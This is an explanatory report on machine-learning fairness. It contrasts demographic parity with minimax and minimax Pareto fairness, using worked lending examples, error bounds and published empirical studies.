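# Demographic parity and minimax fairness: how equal selection rates can conflict with worst-group performance when the data are biased

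## Groups, error rates and biased datasets

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program trained on past cases, that makes a yes-or-no prediction about each person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. When banks, employers or hospitals act on such predictions, some groups may fare worse than others, and researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for deciding when a classifier is fair. Two of these, demographic parity and minimax fairness, can conflict. Demographic parity requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Minimax fairness requires that the error for the worst-served group be as small as possible, even if groups then receive the favourable decision at different rates. Supporters of the two criteria disagree more when the data are biased, because nobody can then be sure how often the classifier is wrong.

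### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and wants to predict whether each would repay. A "positive" outcome means repayment. Some work on lending calls default the positive outcome instead, which the textbook chapter *Classification* describes as a frequent source of confusion. Of the applicants, 560 in group A and 100 in group B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, so the base rate is 70% in group A and 50% in group B.

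These figures are invented, but real datasets look similar. In the German credit data, a standard test set in this field, 81% of the people are over 25. Of these, 73% count as good credit risks, compared with 58% of the younger group (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*).

Suppose the lender's classifier produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
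|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 504 | 70 |
| Would repay, refused | 56 | 30 |
| Would default, approved | 48 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 192 | 90 |
| Base rate | 70% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 69% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Group risk (error rate) | 13% | 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier approves. The true positive rate is the share approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among those who would default. Group risk is the classifier's average loss on one group. The simplest loss is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A group's risk is then its error rate, which is 13% for group A (104 mistakes in 800) and 20% for group B (40 in 200). The worst-group risk is the largest group risk, here 20%. Other losses also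 depend on the classifier's confidence. For example, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a confident mistake adds more to the loss than a less confident one.

Two identities tie the rates together:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

group risk = base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

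For group B the second gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, as in the table. Approving more people raises a group's selection rate, but it lowers the group's risk if those people would repay and raises it if they would default. A lender that tries to close the gap in selection rates can therefore serve group B better or worse, depending on whom it approves.

### Four criteria, and which of them use the outcome

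X is what the lender knows about an applicant (the features), Y is the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), G is the group, and h(X) is the classifier's decision (1 for approval). P(… | …) is the share of people meeting the second condition who also meet the first, and R(h, A) is the risk of classifier h on group A.

- Demographic parity: P(h(X) = 1 | G = A) = P(h(X) = 1 | G = B). Both groups get loans at the same rate.
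- Equal opportunity: P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group.
- Equalized odds: P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0. People who would repay have the same chance in either group, and so do people who would default.
- Risk parity: R(h, A) = R(h, B). The lender is wrong equally often about each group.

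*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) still gives definitions of demographic parity and equalized odds equivalent to those in the 2016 paper. This report uses the term risk parity as in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020). That paper's example is a test by the US standards agency NIST, which found that face recognition systems misidentified Black people at 5 to 10 times the rate for white people. Anyone who treats that comparison as a measure of bias is applying risk parity.

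Equalized odds does not guarantee risk parity. If the lender had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, it would satisfy equalized odds exactly, but its risk would be 13% on group A and 15% on group B, only because their base rates differ.

The classifier in the table fails all four criteria. Since exact equality is rare in practice, researchers usually measure how far a classifier falls short. For demographic parity, *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) uses the absolute difference between the selection rates, which is 29 percentage points here. Other researchers use the ratio, 40/69 or about 0.58, and compare it with 0.8, a threshold that some writers link to the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

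Minimax fairness is not on the list because it does not require any two numbers to be equal. It means choosing the classifier h that makes the larger of R(h, A) and R(h, B) as small as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this goal with the more common one of equalising errors. The lender could reach risk parity by making 56 extra mistakes about group A, which would bring both groups to 20% without changing the worst-group risk. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposes a version that rules this out by also requiring that no available classifier can lower one group's risk without raising another's.

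Demographic parity is the only criterion here defined without the outcome, either as Y or through the risk. An auditor can check it using only the decisions and each applicant's group. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) say this is part of its appeal, since outsiders can often see decisions, while outcomes may be unobserved or badly measured.

The same feature lets a lender satisfy demographic parity while making poor decisions about one group. The lender could approve 69% of group B by lottery. Selection rates would match, but about half of the decisions on group B would be wrong, because the lender would refuse 31 people who would have repaid and approve 69 who would default. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection in general form and add that the problem can arise without malice. A lender with little training data on one group may choose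 almost at random in that group and well in the other.

Criteria based on risk have the opposite weakness, since the lender can compute them only from recorded outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some measures of past repayment cover only formal banks, while immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in group B who would repay are recorded as defaulters, and that these 20 are among the 30 whom the classifier refuses, which is plausible if it learned from similar records. Measured against the records, those 20 wrongful refusals count as correct. Group B's measured risk drops from 20% to 10%, and group A, at 13%, appears to be the worst-served group. A lender following the minimax rule would then try to reduce group A's errors. The selection rates would still be 69% and 40%, so the gap between them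 would remain visible.

Much of the dispute over the two criteria comes from this difference. Demographic parity is measured without the recorded outcomes, so errors in them cannot distort the measurement, but it also ignores any accurate information they contain. It protects against false outcomes less than it may seem to, because many classifiers have equal selection rates and the lender chooses among them by training on the recorded outcomes.

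### Training, and the population behind the data

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n past cases, the lender computes each available classifier's average loss over them,

(1/n) × [loss on case 1 + loss on case 2 + … + loss on case n],

and keeps the classifier with the lowest average. Every case has the same weight, so every group has a weight equal to its share of the data. For the lender the average error is 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 20% = 14.4%. Cutting group A's error rate by one point lowers this average as much as cutting group B's by four, and when a single rule has to serve both groups ERM will tend to favour the larger. To impose a fairness criterion, the lender restricts the search to classifiers that satisfy it and then minimises average loss among those. It has to check the criterion on the training data too, as Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased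 Data*, stress, because it has no other data to check it on.

The benchmark for ERM is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the true population given the features. With 0/1 loss, it approves applicants with features x if P(Y = 1 | X = x) is above one half. If 70% of the applicants with a particular credit file repay, the best decision is to approve them all and be wrong about the 30% who default. Only better features would reduce these errors. A lender that loses more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan would use a threshold above one half. Lenders can only approximate the Bayes-optimal rule, because a finite sample will not contain enough applicants with every possible file.

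The target does not automatically satisfy any of the four fairness criteria. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states that a threshold on the predicted probability is optimal when there are no constraints, but that using the same threshold for everyone generally violates group criteria. With accurate data, a fairness constraint can therefore leave average accuracy unchanged or reduce it, but cannot raise it above the Bayes-optimal level.

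This reasoning changes when the data are biased. The true distribution is the population that the classifier will serve, with its actual features, groups and outcomes. The observed data are the sample on which the lender trains and checks the classifier. If they come from a different distribution, ERM minimizes error on the wrong distribution, and collecting more data of the same kind only makes it do so more reliably. Testing on held-out cases will not expose the problem if those cases come from the same source. Researchers can avoid this in experiments by adding the bias themselves, as Ceccon and colleagues do when they corrupt the training and validation data but leave the test data clean. A working lender cannot do the same because it has no clean test set.

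When the training data are biased, a fairness constraint might help by excluding classifiers that look accurate only because the data are wrong. Blum and Stangl define success as recovering the Bayes-optimal classifier of the true distribution by training on biased data.

"True" here means accurate, and data can accurately describe an unjust situation. Mitchell and colleagues separate statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it is, from societal bias, which would remain even if measurement were perfect. If group B has a lower base rate because of generations of low wages, a flawless dataset will still show that lower rate. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) instead defines bias relative to an imagined fair world, in which a chosen fairness criterion already holds, and treats the observed data as a distorted view of that world. A claim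 that a method recovers "the truth" can therefore refer to the world as it is or to the fair world, and the second meaning depends on an assumption about the fair world that no dataset can confirm.

### Three kinds of dataset bias

Examples may be missing from the data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Under-representation bias means that some kinds of people are missing more often than others, and the term covers two situations. Ceccon and colleagues remove members of the disadvantaged group whatever their outcome, which leaves fewer examples but, on average, the same base rate. Blum and Stangl remove only the group's positive cases, which lowers its apparent base rate. For example, if 100 of the 200 people in group B would repay and half of those 100 were missing from the data, the apparent base rate would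 fall from 50% to 33%.

Label bias means that recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in one direction, for one group. Favier and colleagues recount how a widely used American health care algorithm used the cost of patients' care to represent their need. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the label understated how ill they were. Blum and Stangl study errors in one direction, where some positive cases in group B are recorded as negative, while Favier and colleagues also allow errors in a group's favour.

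The data may also be corrupt in ways that nobody can specify. The organisers of an online poll, for instance, can seldom verify who answered or whether the answers are honest. Konstantinov and Lampert model this case with an imaginary adversary who knows both the true distribution and the training method. Each example is marked at random with a fixed probability below one half, and the adversary may replace every marked example with anything, including a false group membership. This assumption is useful even when nobody has tampered with the data, because a method that withstands the adversary will also withstand any accidental damage to the same examples. The lender sees only the finished dataset and cannot tell which examples are genuine.

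## What demographic parity costs when groups differ in outcome rates

We assume for now that the data have none of the biases just described. Demographic parity need not reduce accuracy when two groups have the same base rate, because a classifier that made no mistakes would select both groups at that rate. If the base rates differ, such a classifier would violate parity, so a lender that insists on parity has to accept some errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower limit on those errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

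### A lower bound on the error rates

A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through mistakes. Each wrongful approval pushes the selection rate up and each wrongful refusal pushes it down, so the distance between the two rates never exceeds the group's error rate. Let b be a group's base rate, R its error rate, and s the selection rate that both groups share under parity. The proof then takes three lines:

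1. |b(A) − s| ≤ R(A)
2. |s − b(B)| ≤ R(B)
3. |b(A) − b(B)| ≤ |b(A) − s| + |s − b(B)| ≤ R(A) + R(B)

Under parity, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates, so the worst-group risk is at least half that difference. Zhao and Gordon studied fair representations, which are transformed features that make a person's group hard to infer, but the bound holds for any classifier that satisfies parity, however the lender trained it.

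Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and that the lender can predict repayment perfectly. With 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, as before, 480 people in A and 60 in B would repay. If the lender approves exactly these 540 people, it makes no errors in either group, which is the minimax solution because worst-group risk cannot be lower than zero. But the selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the lender fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

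To satisfy parity, the lender must use the same selection rate for both groups. Any rate between 30% and 60% produces wrongful refusals in group A, wrongful approvals in group B, or both, and the two error rates add up to 30%.

| Selection rate in both groups | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 24% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 6% |

The lowest worst-group risk available under parity is 15%, at a selection rate of 45%. But a lender that minimises average error subject to parity will choose 60%, because group A is four times as large. Group B then has an error rate of 30%, all from false positives, because the lender approves 60 of the 140 people in group B who would default. The overall error is only 6%. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can stay small while a minority group's error is large. If the group sizes were reversed,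 the lender would select 30% of each group, and group A would have a 30% error rate, all from wrongful refusals.

Under approximate parity, each percentage point of difference allowed between the selection rates lowers the bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates by one point. If the lender is allowed a 10-point gap, the error rates must add up to at least 20%, and the worst-group risk can fall to 10% if the lender selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. If the lender only has to meet the 80 percent ratio, its most accurate choice is to approve 60% of group A and 48% of group B, which leaves group B with an error rate of 18%.

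The bound is most informative about very accurate classifiers. The earlier example had base rates of 70% and 50%, so under parity the error rates must add up to at least 20%. But that lender's error rates already added up to 33% without parity, and the theorem does not show whether parity would raise them. That depends on which decisions the lender would have to change.

### Why the smaller group gets more of the errors

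For an imperfect predictor, the Bayes-optimal rule approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above one half. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived the most accurate rule that satisfies parity. It also uses thresholds, but a different one for each group. If group A would otherwise have the higher selection rate, the thresholds are

threshold for A = 1/2 + t / (2 × A's share of the population)

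threshold for B = 1/2 − t / (2 × B's share of the population)

The lender starts with t at zero and raises it until the selection rates match. Because each group's share is in the denominator, the smaller group's threshold moves further. With shares of 80% and 20%, it moves four times as far. If the rates match when t is 0.08, applicants in group A need a 55% chance of repaying and applicants in group B need 30%.

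This happens because one percentage point of group B is fewer people than one percentage point of group A. Raising group B's selection rate by one point takes 2 extra approvals, while lowering group A's by one point takes 8 extra refusals. Approving someone with a 30% chance of repaying adds 0.4 expected errors, because approval is wrong with probability 0.7 and refusal with probability 0.3. Refusing someone with a 55% chance adds only 0.1. Two approvals at 0.4 and eight refusals at 0.1 both add 0.8 expected errors, so at these thresholds the lender can't reduce errors by shifting more of the adjustment to either group. The smaller group ends up with the less accurate rule because its errors count for less in the average.

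In the example with perfect prediction, group B's threshold falls to zero. All 140 applicants in group B who would default are then exactly at the threshold, so the lender has to pick 60 of them at random. Zeng and colleagues' formula allows for this randomisation. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) uses the same thresholds, but the "minimax" in its title refers to the worst case in statistical estimation, not to the worst-served group.

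Closing the gap in selection rates usually reduces accuracy more steeply as the gap narrows. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap, so removing each further point of the gap loses at least as much accuracy as removing the one before. The first changes affect borderline applicants, for whom approval and refusal are almost equally likely to be mistakes. Later changes override more confident predictions. A lender with many borderline applicants can therefore remove part of the gap with little loss of accuracy, but a perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so every decision changed to narrow the gap is an error.

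### When the lender may not use the group

These thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently. The law may forbid this, or the lender may not have the information. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity without using the group directly. The optimal prediction depends on the expected outcome given the applicant's features and on a comparison between groups. This comparison uses the probability that someone with those features belongs to each group, divided by the group's share of the population. In effect, the best group-blind rule estimates the group and uses the estimate. Divol and Gaucher cite an earlier proof of the same pattern for yes-or-no decisions, where the threshold depends on the probabilities of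 group membership.

This changes who benefits within each group. Members of group A whose files resemble group B's get a more lenient threshold, and members of group B whose files resemble group A's get a stricter one. When the lender can use group membership, the optimal rule never favours an applicant over someone from the same group who is more likely to repay. Divol and Gaucher proved that a group-blind rule generally does not guarantee this. A postcode with no bearing on repayment could decide an application because it hints at the applicant's group. They describe this as an indirect form of the differential treatment that the ban was meant to prevent.

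Parity can also reduce accuracy much more when the lender can't see applicants' group membership. Suppose again that the lender predicts repayment perfectly, but that the files reveal nothing about group membership beyond what repayment itself reveals. Any rule then approves the same share of would-be repayers in both groups, and the same share of would-be defaulters. Group A has more repayers, so the selection rates can match only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. The lender therefore can't benefit from its perfect predictions, and its most accurate option is to approve everyone, which gives an error rate of 40% in group A and 70% in group B. If it could use group membership, it could achieve parity with error rates of 0% and 30%.

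### Conflicts with other fairness criteria

The same arithmetic shows why demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds. Under equalized odds both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), so the gap in selection rates is

s(A) − s(B) = [b(A) − b(B)] × (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a lender's approval rate for people who would repay is the same in both groups, and its approval rate for people who would default is also the same in both groups. If the groups' repayment rates differ, their overall approval rates can be equal only if people who would repay and people who would default are equally likely to get a loan.

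Equal opportunity is easier to combine with parity because it doesn't constrain false positive rates. In the example with perfect prediction, selecting 60% of each group satisfies both criteria. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan, and the false positive rate is 0% in group A and 43% in group B. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) describes a school that might want this combination when choosing students for extra tutoring. The school wants to select privileged and underprivileged students at equal rates without unfairly passing over those who badly need help.

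Calibration requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. A group's average predicted probability then equals its base rate. If the base rates differ, the two groups cannot have the same distribution of predicted probabilities, so they cannot satisfy Divol and Gaucher's definition of parity for scores. A similar conflict arises for yes-or-no decisions if the lender wants both groups to have the same repayment rate among approved applicants and the same rate among refused applicants. Parity means approving the same share of each group, so matching both repayment rates would require equal base rates. Parity does allow the lender to match the rate among approved applicants alone. In the example, selecting 30% of each group achieves this because every approved applicant repays, but half of the would-be repayers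 in group A are refused.

Dropping demographic parity would not remove every conflict. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, equalized odds also conflicts with calibration-type criteria. Zhao and Gordon restate a theorem by Chouldechova to this effect, and a related one by Kleinberg and colleagues.

Bell and colleagues reply that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They first considered lenders who want false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy to match across groups within a tolerance γ. If the base rates differ by d, and d is at least 2γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can meet this requirement is

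4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

The share is 75% with a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, and zero with no tolerance. This share counts useless classifiers along with good ones, so they also examined precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. They again found many workable combinations, including accurate ones, when the tolerance was 5 points and the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

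They then searched five real datasets for sets of people whose selection would meet the tolerances for false positives, false negatives and precision. For a task about commuting time, where base rates differed by up to 21 points between racial groups, they found suitable sets when selecting between 5% and 55% of people. For a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates for rural and urban students differed by 18 points, they found none. The search used the true outcomes, so even where suitable sets exist, ordinary training might not find them.

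None of these criteria is demographic parity, and tolerances help less when parity is one of the requirements. Suppose a lender allows gaps of 5 points in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. If the base rates are 60% and 30%, the equation above, adjusted for these tolerances, limits the difference between the true and false positive rates to 33 points in each group. The classifier in the earlier lending table had differences of 70 and 60 points, so the lender would lose about half of its ability to tell repayers from defaulters. If the base rates were only 10 points apart, the same tolerances would allow an almost perfect classifier. Bell and colleagues' reply is therefore convincing when base rates differ moderately, but when they differ greatly, parity still makes the classifier much worse at telling the two apart.

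### Who gains and who loses from a false positive

An error rate counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally, although they affect people differently. In the example, under parity, the lender gives loans to 60 people in group B who will default. The lender loses money, and Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* that default can bankrupt the borrower too. If these were scholarships instead, the 60 people would probably be glad to get them, and the funder would bear the cost. A 30% error rate in group B would then mean that the group receives more scholarships than the eligibility rule was meant to give it.

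The same error can have different consequences for different people. Mitchell and colleagues note that standard evaluations treat all individuals as interchangeable, although being refused a loan for education may change a person's life much more than being refused a similar loan for a holiday home.

When the number of positive decisions is fixed, each extra approval in group B takes one from group A. Suppose the lender has money for exactly 540 loans. Under parity it must select 54% of each group, so it refuses 48 people in group A who would repay and lends to 48 people in group B who would not. With money for only 300 loans, the lender can satisfy parity by approving 240 people in group A and 60 in group B, all of whom will repay, and no other choice would make fewer errors overall. Parity also adds no errors overall if the lender has to make 600 or more loans. Goethals and colleagues observed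 a similar pattern in experiments, where the cost of fairness was usually highest when the selection rate was close to that of the unconstrained classifier, and lower on either side.

When loans are scarce, the minimax rule can give repayers in group B a much lower chance of a loan than repayers in group A. With 300 loans, the lender reaches the lowest possible worst-group risk, 24%, by giving 288 loans to group A and 12 to group B. It would wrongly refuse 192 of the 480 repayers in group A and 48 of the 60 in group B. Those refusals make up 24% of each group, but a repayer's chance of a loan would be 60% in group A and 20% in group B. Parity would give all 60 repayers in group B a loan. Which criterion serves group B better therefore depends on how many loans there are, and on whether harm is measured by errors per member of the group or by refusals of people who qualify.

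### Measured effects on tables of personal data

Few experiments on fairness constraints report the error rate of the worst-served group. Zhao and Gordon's own test gives enough information to calculate it. They used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 31% for men and 11% for women, and men made up about two thirds of the sample. They trained a neural network with a penalty whenever a second network could infer a person's sex from its internal features, and raised the weight of the penalty step by step. Their published totals and differences imply these group error rates:

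| Weight of the penalty | Parity gap (points) | Error for men | Error for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 5 closed most of the gap, shrinking it by almost 16 points, while the worst-group risk rose by about half a point. Women, the smaller group, lost somewhat more accuracy than men, as the threshold formula would predict. The last increase in the penalty narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points and added at least 2.9 points to each group's error. This is one dataset and one method, but the results are consistent with each further reduction in the gap adding more error as the gap approaches zero.

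Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested whether fairness methods help one group at the expense of another. The eight methods they tested altered the training data, changed the training process or adjusted the finished predictions. They ran each method 20 times on each of 32 tasks, which were drawn from five datasets and four types of model and each involved a single sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's fell in 52% and rose in 7%. True positive rates followed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues therefore call the methods zero-sum.

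The average changes were modest. Reweighting the training examples, for instance, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate from 35% to 38% and lowered the advantaged group's from 49% to 45%. The trade-off also depended partly on how the method was applied. When Chen and colleagues applied the leading method only to the disadvantaged group, that group gained, the advantaged group kept its benefits, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied it to everyone. The overall selection rate was only one point higher on average than when everyone was included, but a lender with a fixed number of loans could not use this approach.

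The study measured selection rates and true and false positive rates, but not each group's error rate. This omission matters because false positives in the disadvantaged group also rose significantly in 61% of combinations. Chen and colleagues count these as benefits because a positive prediction is the favourable outcome in their tasks, but they count as errors in group risk. FairSMOTE, a method that rebalances the training data and removes labels it identifies as biased, raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 8.1 points on average and its false positive rate by 5.0. Changes of that size reduce a group's error rate only if its base rate is above about 38%. In a group with a base rate of 11%, like the women in the Adult data, they would raise the error rate by about 3.5 points.

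Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, part of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. Any organisation can add the tool to a finished model, where it sets separate thresholds for each group to meet a chosen criterion. The eight evaluations covered fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education, with two or three models in each evaluation. The demographic parity constraint narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially below 5 points.

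Narla's own checks make the result for large gaps look better. Four of the five failures came from measuring the gap between the most and least favoured groups when some groups were tiny. One test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. After Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap narrowed in 13 of 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a model that had almost memorised its training data, and the failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records instead. However, two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, so the 14 cases are not all independent.

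Three of the four small gaps grew, but this result is weaker than it looks. All four cases come from two lending datasets, and the increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, which left every gap below 4 points. These results support Narla's advice to check for a disparity before applying a constraint, but they are not evidence of serious harm.

A model can have a small gap in selection rates and still treat people very differently than before. In data from the lending platform Lending Club, where a positive prediction means default, one model initially flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Under the parity constraint, it flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Parity may not be the main cause of this increase, because the tool also chose thresholds to maximise balanced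 accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight despite their different numbers. Narla did not test that change on its own. The study reports gaps, ratios and, for five of the evaluations, overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the worst-served group's error rose or fell.

### Levelling down in computer vision

A lender that reached risk parity by making 56 extra mistakes about group A, as in the earlier example, would be levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Many philosophers have criticised this. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to the usual practice of enforcing equality while otherwise maximising accuracy.

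In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that all seven existing fairness methods they tested on image classifiers of that period reduced accuracy even in the worst-served group, by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. Six of the seven also reduced accuracy in the best-served group. The classifiers predicted 13 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, for people labelled male or not male in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Unlike Chen and colleagues and Narla, Zietlow and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst-served group, but the methods they tested mostly aimed at equal opportunity or equalized odds, so the results are not direct evidence about demographic parity.

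One method added a penalty for unequal true positive rates during training. It cut the average gap between the groups from 12.5 points to 3.8, but it lowered the rate in both groups, from 74% to 56% in one and from 61% to 52% in the other. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.9%. Two of the methods, however, raised the lower group's true positive rate while reducing its accuracy, so whether they helped depends on the measure.

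Zietlow and colleagues attribute the losses to the capacity of the models. A large image classifier can fit its training photographs almost perfectly. Both groups then have almost no training errors, so a constraint based on errors is already satisfied. The gap appears only on new photographs, where the model generalises less well for one group. Constraints checked on the training data don't measure this gap, but anything that makes the model worse for everyone can still narrow it, because a random classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly. Models for tables of personal data usually cannot fit their training data so closely, which may be one reason Chen and colleagues found transfers between groups instead of losses for all. The two studies also used different measures, since an extra false positive counts as a benefit in one and an error in the other.

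More varied training data worked better. Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic photographs, adding more for whichever group the model currently served worst, and raised worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4%. When they divided people into four groups, by both sex and the attribute to predict, worst-group accuracy rose much more, from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Where accuracy is what matters, they recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-served group, and collecting more data for that group if the error is too high.

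## The minimax Pareto definition of fairness

Zietlow and colleagues advise judging a model by its worst-served group, but several models may serve that group equally well and differ greatly in how they treat everyone else. In 2020, Martinez and colleagues proposed a definition that narrows the choice by combining the minimax rule with Pareto efficiency, a term from economics for a situation in which no change could help somebody without hurting somebody else.

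### Risk vectors and the Pareto front

Martinez and colleagues treat each group's risk as a separate quantity to minimise, instead of combining the risks into one average. Every classifier h then has a risk vector, which is a list with one entry for each group:

r(h) = (R(h, A), R(h, B), …)

One classifier dominates another if its risk is no higher for any group and lower for at least one. An available classifier is efficient if no other available classifier dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of efficient classifiers. A lender using an efficient classifier can lower one group's risk only by raising another's. Martinez and colleagues describe an efficient classifier as one that does "no unnecessary harm".

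Suppose the lender can choose among four classifiers. L is the one from the first lending table, and M is its levelled-down version, which makes 56 extra mistakes about group A.

| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Worst-group risk | Gap (points) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10% | 26% | 26% | 16 | 13.2% |
| L | 13% | 20% | 20% | 7 | 14.4% |
| M | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20.0% |
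| N | 25% | 17% | 25% | 8 | 23.4% |

L dominates M because it makes fewer mistakes about group A and no more about group B. No other classifier is dominated, so the front consists of K, L and N.

Efficiency alone rules out very little. Ordinary training would choose K, which has the lowest overall error, and K is efficient even though it is wrong about group B more than twice as often as about group A. Any classifier with the lowest average loss is efficient, because a classifier that dominated it would have an even lower average. Efficiency also depends on which classifiers are available. If the lender bought better data about its applicants, it might be able to train a classifier that dominates all four.

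Martinez and colleagues therefore add the minimax rule. A minimax Pareto fair classifier is one that solves

minimise the largest of R(h, A), R(h, B), …, over all h on the Pareto front.

In the table, this is L. The definition does not depend on group sizes, because each risk is an average within one group. If group B had 20 applicants instead of 200, L would still be the answer, although the overall errors of K, L and N would change.

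### Why plain minimax is not enough

A lender that only minimised the worst-group risk would have no reason to prefer L to M, since both have a worst-group risk of 20%. The efficiency requirement excludes M, and it never raises the worst-group risk, because any classifier that dominates a minimax classifier has a worst-group risk that is no higher.

M is still weakly efficient, which means that no available classifier lowers the risk of every group at once, since nothing in the table improves on M for both groups. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) point out in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that minimising only the worst-group risk guarantees just weak efficiency, so methods that do this can select a dominated classifier.

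Whether that happens depends on the loss. Han and colleagues prove that weakly efficient classifiers are always efficient when the loss is strictly convex, as the Brier score is. Suppose two models have the same risk on group B but make different predictions about its members, and one is worse for group A. Averaging their predictions gives a model with a lower risk on group B than either, and a lower risk on group A than the worse model, so the worse model was not weakly efficient. This argument works only if the models' predictions differ for someone in group B. A model that can tell the groups apart could make the same predictions for group B as another model and still do worse on group A, and then only the efficiency requirement excludes it. The 0/1 loss is not convex, so a lender that counts mistakes can easily face a tie like the one between L and M.

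With three or more groups, efficient classifiers can have the same worst-group risk. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 20%, 18% and 5% in groups A, B and C, and another has 20%, 12% and 14%. Both have a worst-group risk of 20%, and neither dominates the other. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may allow more than one answer. Diana and colleagues break such ties by choosing the classifier with the lowest overall error. If the three groups made up 50%, 20% and 30% of applicants, they would choose the first classifier, whose overall error is 15.1% against 16.6% for the second. This rule also removes the need for a separate efficiency requirement, because a dominated classifier cannot have the lowest overall error among those that tie.

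*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends the minimax idea. Among the classifiers with the smallest worst-group risk, it選 chooses those with the smallest second-highest risk, then the smallest third-highest, and so on. In the example, this favours the classifier with 12% and 14%, because 14% is below 18%. Any classifier that meets this criterion exactly is also minimax Pareto fair.

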